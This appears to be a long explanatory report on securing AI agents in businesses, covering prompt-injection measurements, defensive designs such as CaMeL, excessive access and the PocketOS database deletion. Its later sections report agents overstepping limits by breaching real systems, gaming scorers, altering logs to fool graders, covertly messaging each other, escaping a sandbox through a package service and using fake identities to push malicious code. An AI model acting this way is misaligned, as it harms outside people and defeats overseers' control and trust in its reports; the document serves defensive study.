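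*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked across many tasks and on models from several companies, so changing supplier may not protect an organisation from them.

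An agent's task can affect how easily attackers steer it as much as the model does. In February 2026, Anthropic published tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Automated attackers never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. With 200 attempts, the attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. An organisation that read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model use a web browser.

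Newer models may resist attacks better than these. But in the contest, a model's capability was only weakly connected to its resistance, so an organisation can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

A success rate of 2% sounds low, but an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of 100 attempts fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

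1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%.

Under the same assumptions, the attacker passes a 50% chance of success at the 35th email.

Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the others, which is doubtful here. For example, the 2% could be an average over 100 companies, two with agents that always fall for the attack and 98 with agents that never do. An attacker who sends 100 emails to one of these companies, chosen at random, would still have only a 2% chance of success. Depending on how closely the results are linked, a 2% average rate can therefore mean anything from a 2% to an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

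Test results fall between these extremes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a different prompt injection test, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, attackers would succeed in about 38% of cases within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. Repetition helped the attackers a great deal, but in 37% of cases all 100 attempts failed.

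Real attackers may do better or worse than such calculations suggest. They can learn from failed attempts and rewrite their text, which raises the chance of success on later attempts, but the company can learn from those failures too. David C recommends logging enough to notice suspicious activity, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works. If the accounts-payable agent tries to make five forbidden changes in one morning, the company has a chance to stop it before a sixth attempt succeeds.

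Attackers also get more chances when an agent reads more emails. An attack success rate that is acceptable for an employee who asks a chatbot about one document may be unacceptable for an agent that processes thousands of messages a month.

### Designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore malicious instructions, so some researchers have designed agents to do little harm even if the model obeys them. David C recommends this approach and cites two papers from 2025 as starting points.

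Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a general rule: once an agent has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results, so the results can't influence it.
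- **Plan then execute:** The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted input. An email can't add a step, but it can still affect the details of one, such as the text of a reply.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as an amount. A malicious invoice can then corrupt only its own answer.
- **Dual LLM:** One model can use tools but never reads untrusted input, while a second reads that input but has no tools.
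- **Code then execute:** The model writes a complete program for the job before the system opens any untrusted content.
- **Context minimisation:** The system removes text from the prompt when later steps no longer need it, so an instruction in that text can't affect them.

All of these designs make an agent less flexible. The action selector is the safest, but it turns the agent into something close to a conventional menu. A company would choose among the designs based on how much freedom a job needs.

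*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which combines two of these ideas with a system for tracking data. If the finance manager asked a CaMeL agent to prepare this week's payments, the agent would work as follows.

1. A privileged model reads the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the amounts, looks up each supplier's account and drafts the payments.
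2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads each email and returns the particular details that the program asks for, such as an invoice number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these labels with the company's security policies, and blocks the call or asks a person if a policy does not allow it.

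The thief's instruction to change the bank details would have no effect, because the program contains no step for changing them and the model that reads the email can't add one. If the manager had also asked the agent to update suppliers' records, the program would contain such a step. The new account number would then carry a label showing that it came from an email, and a policy could require an employee to confirm it.

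Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for studying prompt injection. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive.

The loss of seven percentage points is uneven across tasks, though it seems small in return for a guarantee. CaMeL has most difficulty when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. For example, the manager could not tell it to "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", because the privileged model would have to write the program without knowing what they had asked for. Much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle such open-ended requests.

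The guarantee also doesn't cover the accuracy of what the agent reads. CaMeL prevents an email from adding actions or sending data where the policies forbid it, but if a fraudulent invoice gives the wrong amount, the quarantined model will extract that amount. The company must also write the policies and keep them up to date. If they require confirmation too often, employees may start to approve requests without reading them.

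Later work extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a system in which a trusted model writes the whole plan in advance, including branches for the different things that might appear on the screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also identifies a new attack called branch steering. The attacker can't write new instructions, but can change what appears on the screen so that the agent follows a legitimate branch of the plan at the wrong moment. For example, a fake error message might send the agent down the branch meant for real errors.

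Companies that buy agents can't yet count on getting these protections. According to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM design when the article was published. Sophos sells security products, so it has an interest in this gap. It advises organisations to start with measures they can deploy within six months rather than wait for harnesses to mature.

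A company can apply part of the idea with products that already exist. The joint guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. One agent could read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with fixed fields for the invoice number, amount and date. A second agent, which never sees the emails, could draft payments from the form using the bank details already on record. The form would need to exclude free text, since an instruction could pass through it to the second agent. Changes of bank details would go to an employee, who would phone the supplier before editing the record.

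## What goes wrong when an agent has more access than it needs?

When an AI agent has more access than its task needs, an ordinary mistake or a successful attack can do far more damage. In April 2026, a coding agent on a routine job in a test environment deleted a company's live database in nine seconds, using a credential that the founder had created for managing web domains. Researchers have found excess access throughout the public software that agents rely on, but they know much less about the agents running inside companies. Most of the remedies come from ordinary IT security, but teams skip them because they take work to set up and make agents slower or less flexible.

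### The three parts of excessive agency

Excessive agency means giving an agent more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) describes it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever caused that output. Removing unnecessary access therefore limits the damage from both prompt injection and accidental errors.

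| Cause | Meaning | Example from the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | A tool can do things the job does not require | The document search can also edit and delete contracts |
| Too many permissions | The credential behind a tool allows more than the job requires | The supplier-record editor can change every field, although the agent only needs to update bank details |
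| Too much autonomy | The agent can take high-impact actions without an independent check | The agent changes a supplier's account number and nobody confirms it |

A tool's functions are the actions it offers the agent, and its permissions are the actions the system behind it allows. If a company removes the delete function from the document search but leaves the tool's credential able to delete, the agent can no longer delete contracts through that tool. Anyone who obtains the credential still can, including an agent that finds it in a file.

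The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners discusses the same problem under privilege risks and design and configuration risks, without using OWASP's term. OWASP has since moved the problem from sixth to third in the August 2026 edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

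### How agents come to have too much access

Developers often give an agent too much access from the start because they can't be sure which tools it will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents' flexibility tempts developers to grant a wide range of tools and credentials up front. Someone complains when an agent stops because it has too little access, but everything appears to work when it has too much.

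Even a careful developer may find no single right way to apply least privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, 30% to 33% of tasks had more than one smallest set of permissions, and these sets allowed different operations. The figure for Google was 3%. A developer might have to choose, for example, between letting an agent read every mailbox and letting it both read and change one, and either choice gives the agent access it does not need.

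Access also grows over time. A team may try out a tool, replace it with a better one and leave the old one connected. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that new features request extra permissions, but nobody removes those permissions when the features are retired. Access can even grow without the organisation deciding to extend it. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), almost all the applications that connect to these servers enable new tools automatically. If the supplier of the company's document search added a function for amending contracts, the accounts-payable agent could use it immediately.

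A confused deputy arises when the system receiving a request checks only the agent's authority. Suppose a warehouse employee, who isn't allowed to edit supplier records, asks the accounts-payable agent to correct a supplier's account number. The finance system correctly confirms that the agent is allowed to edit those records and accepts the request, but it has no information about who asked for the change. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, describe the same gap in MCP. The systems behind an MCP server receive only the server's identity, so they cannot determine which agent made the request or why.

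OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the permissions of the user the agent is serving. The finance system would then refuse requests from insiders who lack authority, such as the warehouse employee. This does little against outsiders who write text that the agent reads. It would not stop the thief's email described earlier, because the agent handles suppliers' emails on behalf of the finance manager, who is allowed to change bank details.

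Credentials create security risks when they last too long or when several agents share them. A long-lived key works for whoever holds it until someone cancels it. If three agents share one key and an attacker hijacks one of them, the company can't cut off that agent without stopping the other two, and its logs may not show which agent did what. An attacker who steals an agent's key can also impersonate the agent. The agencies warn that this is hard to detect, because security tools look for unusual behaviour and the attacker is using a trusted identity.

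Finally, some systems check an agent's permissions only once, when it starts. If the company notices a suspicious change at noon and withdraws the agent's right to edit supplier records, a tool that stored the morning's approval will keep making edits. Huang and colleagues found that many MCP servers also apply a stored approval to any caller. A different agent can then use it, and so can a stranger if the server is reachable over a network.

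### The procurement scenario, step by step

Most of these mechanisms appear in the procurement scenario that the agencies use to illustrate privilege risks.

| What happens | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it grants broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. | Broad permissions at the start |
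| It evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. | A check that nobody repeats |
| Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust it without checking. | Influence that grows over time |
| An attacker takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. | A tool that can use the agent's full authority |
| The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not. | Confused deputy |
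| The logs record the actions under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate and detection takes longer. | Weak identity controls |

The compromised tool was "low-risk" only if judged by its purpose. Even a currency converter, if it runs with the agent's credentials, is as dangerous as the payment system those credentials open. An organisation reviewing its tools should therefore check what each one can access as well as what it is for.

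The same attack on the accounts-payable agent would be somewhat less dangerous. Because that agent doesn't have permission to release payments, the company would have a chance to prevent the theft.

### How much access do agents really have?

The best measurements cover public software that agents use, and they suggest that weak access control is common. Huang and colleagues analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that 2,846 (46.4%) had missing, stored or reused authorisation. The share was 52% among servers for software developers, and popular servers had the same problems. An attacker couldn't necessarily exploit all of these servers, since a company can place a badly designed one behind its own network controls.

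*My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and looked for ones that could reach more of a computer's files than they needed. Of the 4,806 servers screened more closely, 787 could work with files although no registry listed them as file tools. That figure overstates the problem, because many programs have a good reason to save files. A more reliable figure is the 150 vulnerable instances that the researchers confirmed by running the software.

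Similar problems affect agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that prepare an agent for a type of task. *SkillScope* (2026) found over-privileged behaviour in 2,211 skills in the "tools" category alone. Some collected or sent out more data than the user's task required, and a slightly larger number took unnecessary actions.

Excess access was widespread before organisations began using AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but an agent that uses an existing account also gets all of that account's unused permissions.

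Tests suggest that agents often use more power than a job requires. Parkinson and colleagues report an experiment with 11 agents and 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) also reports substantial over-privilege in an evaluation of ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The errors increased when requests were incomplete or emphasised convenience, as hurried requests at work often do.

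Evidence from inside companies is weaker and comes mostly from vendors. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey that Dimensional Research conducted for SailPoint, which sells software for managing identities and access and so benefits from alarming answers. In the survey, 39% of organisations reported that their agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 23% reported that someone had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. These figures are self-reported, and they don't show how much access the agents had or how often the incidents occurred.

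### What excess access has cost

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, the product Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of what happened. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. Together they show how the permissions combined:

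1. Crane created a Railway token, a kind of digital key, to add and remove web domains. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account.
2. The token was long-lived and remained in a file that the coding agent could read.
3. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token and found Crane's.
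4. Railway's programming interface accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have been reversible for 48 hours.
5. The volume held the live database, and the deletion made its backups unavailable to PocketOS as well.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but the agent did not follow them. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire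 database* (2026).

The two companies disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Such a token might not have prevented the loss. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, the token would have needed access to the live environment, where the database also was. The safest token would have allowed only changes to domains.

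Attackers can exploit excess access without deceiving a model. In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to export large volumes of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported. OAuth tokens let one online service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. The chat agent needed access to sales records, but the tokens gave the same access to anyone who held them.

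In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began when an employee used a work account to sign up for a consumer product from the AI company Context.ai and approved "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai concluded that an attacker had probably stolen a token and used it to enter the employee's Google Workspace account, Field Effect reports. The attacker then reached Vercel's internal systems and exposed settings from some customers' projects, according to Trend Micro. Vercel was not a business customer of Context.ai, so a review of its official suppliers would probably have missed the connection.

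### Remedies and what they cost

The agencies recommend giving every agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates. The company adds that identity to its register of approved agents. When the accounts-payable agent contacts the finance system, each proves its identity to the other, and the finance system applies that agent's own permissions. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the company can cancel that one identity and keep its other agents running. But someone has to create, review and eventually delete an account for each agent. Teams are tempted to lend the agent an employee's login instead, because that takes minutes and the agent works just as well at first.

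Short-lived credentials reduce the value of a stolen key. Before a job, the agent requests a token from an issuing service. The token might let it draft payments for the next 15 minutes. If Crane's token had worked this way, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it. However, long jobs can fail halfway through, older systems may accept only fixed passwords, and a fault in the issuing service can stop every agent at once. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) also points out that existing products set limits for a session or an identity without working out which permissions the task requires. And a hijacked agent can request a new token or do its damage before the old one expires, since a deletion like the one at PocketOS can take just nine seconds.

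A company can also keep reusable credentials out of the agent's reach. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends a vault, a separate system that adds the credential to a request after the agent names the service to use. In a test of one commercial vault, the agent's code completed its requests without holding a reusable credential. This prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but it could still ask the vault to send a harmful request.

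A company needs to check permission at every call to catch such requests. OWASP advises doing this in the systems that receive the requests, not in the model. For a payment, the check could cover whether the agent should have the payment tool at all, whether this step requires it, and whether the supplier and amount are acceptable. It could also limit how much data the tool returns and how much authority the agent passes to another agent.

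These checks add delay and sometimes block legitimate work, and someone must write the rules, which is difficult without training. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. The rules they wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approving actions during the job or using an automatic mode. The rules reduced interruptions but did not reliably save time. A company should probably have its security team write the rules, though the study did not test whether experts do better.

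Asking for approval each time offers less protection if users stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but the approval rate would be similar if users had stopped reading them.

As an alternative to fixed permissions, Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with little authority and borrow more for a limited time, paying from a budget. More powerful access costs more: reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If φ is the fraction of these properties the agent has acquired, the cost is multiplied by:

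1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. The accounts-payable agent has all three because it reads outsiders' emails, sees bank details and edits records, so the company would have to divide its work to comply with this rule. It is not yet known how well the scheme would work in practice.

Narrow tools reduce the number of decisions a model can get wrong. In OWASP's example, an agent needs to save a file. A tool that runs any command on the computer could do this, but a tool that can only write files could do it with far less scope for harm. The company could also build a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number and takes the supplier's account from the finance system. The model then couldn't enter a different account number in a draft, although a fraudulent change to the supplier's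 record would still reach the draft. Each narrow tool takes time to build and maintain, and the agent can't use it for a task nobody foresaw. The company must also remove the general tool, since many agents choose the more powerful option when they have both.

Spending and rate caps limit the damage from failures that the other controls miss. Suppose the company lets the agent draft no more than £50,000 a day in payments to accounts whose details have recently changed. If staff would discover the fraud within two days, a thief could redirect at most £100,000 through those drafts. The cap will sometimes block legitimate payments, for example when a large supplier changes banks just before a big invoice is due. Staff may then raise the limit and forget to lower it. Caps are also useless when one action can cause the whole loss, as at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the database with a single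 call.

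## How do agents cause harm when nobody is attacking them?

An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker when it pursues its task in ways nobody intended, especially if the task is blocked or impossible. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while trying to finish their tasks. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an office agent would do the same. They are more useful for learning which barriers fail, since neither statements in a prompt nor a sandbox that depended on a vulnerable shared service contained the agents.

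### Four behaviour risks

The joint guidance covers this problem under behaviour risks. The 2026 incidents include cases of specification gaming, misread instructions, over-persistence and deception.

Specification gaming means meeting the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In a notice of 11 August, ASD (2026) applied the term to an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for a user. The assistant made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. The gym's booking rule failed to stop the assistant, and the known harm was one customer's lost place. ASD relied on a report by ABC News and does not specify whether the assistant exploited a software flaw or used a function the gym had left open.

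The accounts-payable agent could game its goal in a similar way. If the finance manager asked it to make sure that no invoice was overdue on Friday, it could extend the payment terms in the suppliers' records instead of drafting the payments.

Training can encourage such behaviour. Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI gives an example in its technical report on the July incident, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and received a high score. Developers call this reward hacking. OpenAI has patched most of the reward hacks it has observed, but says some still occur.

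An agent can also misread what it is authorised to do. In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The model found the real company online and recognised that it was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so clearer instructions would probably have helped. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

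An over-persistent agent keeps looking for a way to finish when it should stop and ask. During training at OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular date. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent explored its computer, found that its browser had full administrator rights and used them to change the time. An employee would probably have reported that the site didn't allow the time to be set.

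An agent behaves deceptively when it gives people or other systems a false picture, for example of what it has done. OpenAI found that models which had cheated sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to fool automatic graders. It says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. The two findings may concern different records, but a company should not assume that an agent's own account of its work is complete.

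### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare website on 18 June while researching the country's public healthcare costs, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* describes it as a research model, so it was probably not a product that a customer had deployed. But the case is more relevant to businesses than the security tests are, because the agent's task was ordinary research rather than a hacking exercise.

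An Australian government website offers Medicare statistics that anyone can download anonymously. An OpenAI agent bypassed the site's access controls, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. The government says the agent accessed both public and non-public files, Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

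OpenAI and the government disagree about what else it did. OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it also wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining when he announced the breach. Both say there is no evidence that it reached personal records. The Department of Home Affairs has since issued a mandatory direction to government bodies, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. Public accounts do not explain why a research task led the agent past the site's controls.

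### How sandboxes and network limits work

A sandbox controls what an agent's commands can change on a computer, and a network limit controls which other computers those commands can contact. OpenAI used both in the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

1. The agent ran its commands in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. If the agent deleted every file in the container, the rest of the computer would be unaffected.
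2. Separate network rules determined which addresses the container could contact. In these tests, the rules blocked direct connections to the internet.
3. Some tasks required extra software. The agent could request it from Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network that downloaded software from the internet and kept copies.

The package service was an exception to the network limit because the agent could connect to it and it could connect to the internet. This made the service a potential confused deputy, a program that can be induced to misuse its access on another's behalf. If the agent could choose which requests the service sent, the agent would effectively have internet access, even though its only direct connection was to an internal service, which the network rules permitted.

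A virtual machine is a stronger sandbox for an agent than a container. A container usually shares the core of its operating system with the computer it runs on, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own operating system, but it typically uses more memory and takes longer to start.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, to prove that it succeeded.

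The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another in the package service by putting text into folder names. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for the independent evaluator METR, estimate that about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then exploited flaws in the package service and got through. Over the next few days, agents found Hugging Face users' access keys already exposed on the internet and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

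About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 workers (programs that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers), obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent wrote that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. A few others refused to take part.

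Impossible tasks contributed to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed a message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised them they did not need to stop it. After the package service failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed a credential that many agents had shared and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It says its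 current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

The agents' motive is still partly disputed. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had discovered within hours how to generate the flags, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI accepts in its shorter account that this belief drove much of the attack, but adds that its scorer made no such check, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

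The independent investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company restricted the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and describe those agents as often unreliable.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a flag. Each prompt said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the test environment, which an outside company had built, connected to the internet. The models could therefore reach real systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

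| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked the real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Stolen credentials, bulk download of user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
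| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic has changed its explanation of these cases. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three it had found as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend. The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

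In September, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The strongest support comes from Mythos 5. Early in the test, it reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but it then decided that the internet was simulated. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

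It is still unclear what the models believed, because their written reasoning may not fully reflect how they chose their actions. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 case less closely than the others, and METR has agreed to investigate all four.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 carried out 43 of the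 runs, including nine of those ten.

The worst of these actions came from an agent that wanted an open-source project to accept malicious code. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

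The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The sandbox protected AISI's internal systems, which no agent tried to attack, but nothing limited what agents could do on the internet.

AISI found that some prompts had misled the agent into believing it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompts are only part of the explanation. AISI has not established when the agents understood that they were affecting real people.

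### What the tests can tell an ordinary organisation

A company can't use these tests to estimate how often its own agents will misbehave. ASD (2026) pointed out in a notice of 24 July that OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards that restrict hacking, and that the Hugging Face incident did not reflect normal deployment. The agents in the security tests were also told to attack something, and Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its AISI runs, but an accounts-payable agent using the same model would not be searching for a way into a network.

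The safeguards in commercial products appear to make a large difference. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Anthropic found that the automatic checks in its coding product would have blocked two of the three incidents it analysed in depth. Both companies were testing their own products, so the figures warrant some caution.

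Anthropic also found that one type of monitor, which examines a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that no real systems were involved. A company should therefore check an agent's actions as well as its explanations, for example by comparing each changed bank account with the supplier's contract.

The tests are more informative about what agents do when a task is blocked. On 8 May, an agent in training at OpenAI had the clerical task of completing a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It could not open them without internet access, so it tried to break into the package service to get online. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also doing routine work when it met an obstacle.

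Tasks at work often become impossible because a file is missing or a password has expired. If a supplier's contract were missing the day before the payment run, an over-persistent accounts-payable agent might look for another way into the repository. The company can reduce this risk by telling the agent to report tasks it can't complete and by setting the harness to end a job after a fixed number of steps. OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned about a task. It is now training models to recognise broken tasks and either stop safely or ask for clarification.

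Newer models may be safer, but they are not completely safe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave better on the real internet than these figures suggest.

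### How the agencies responded

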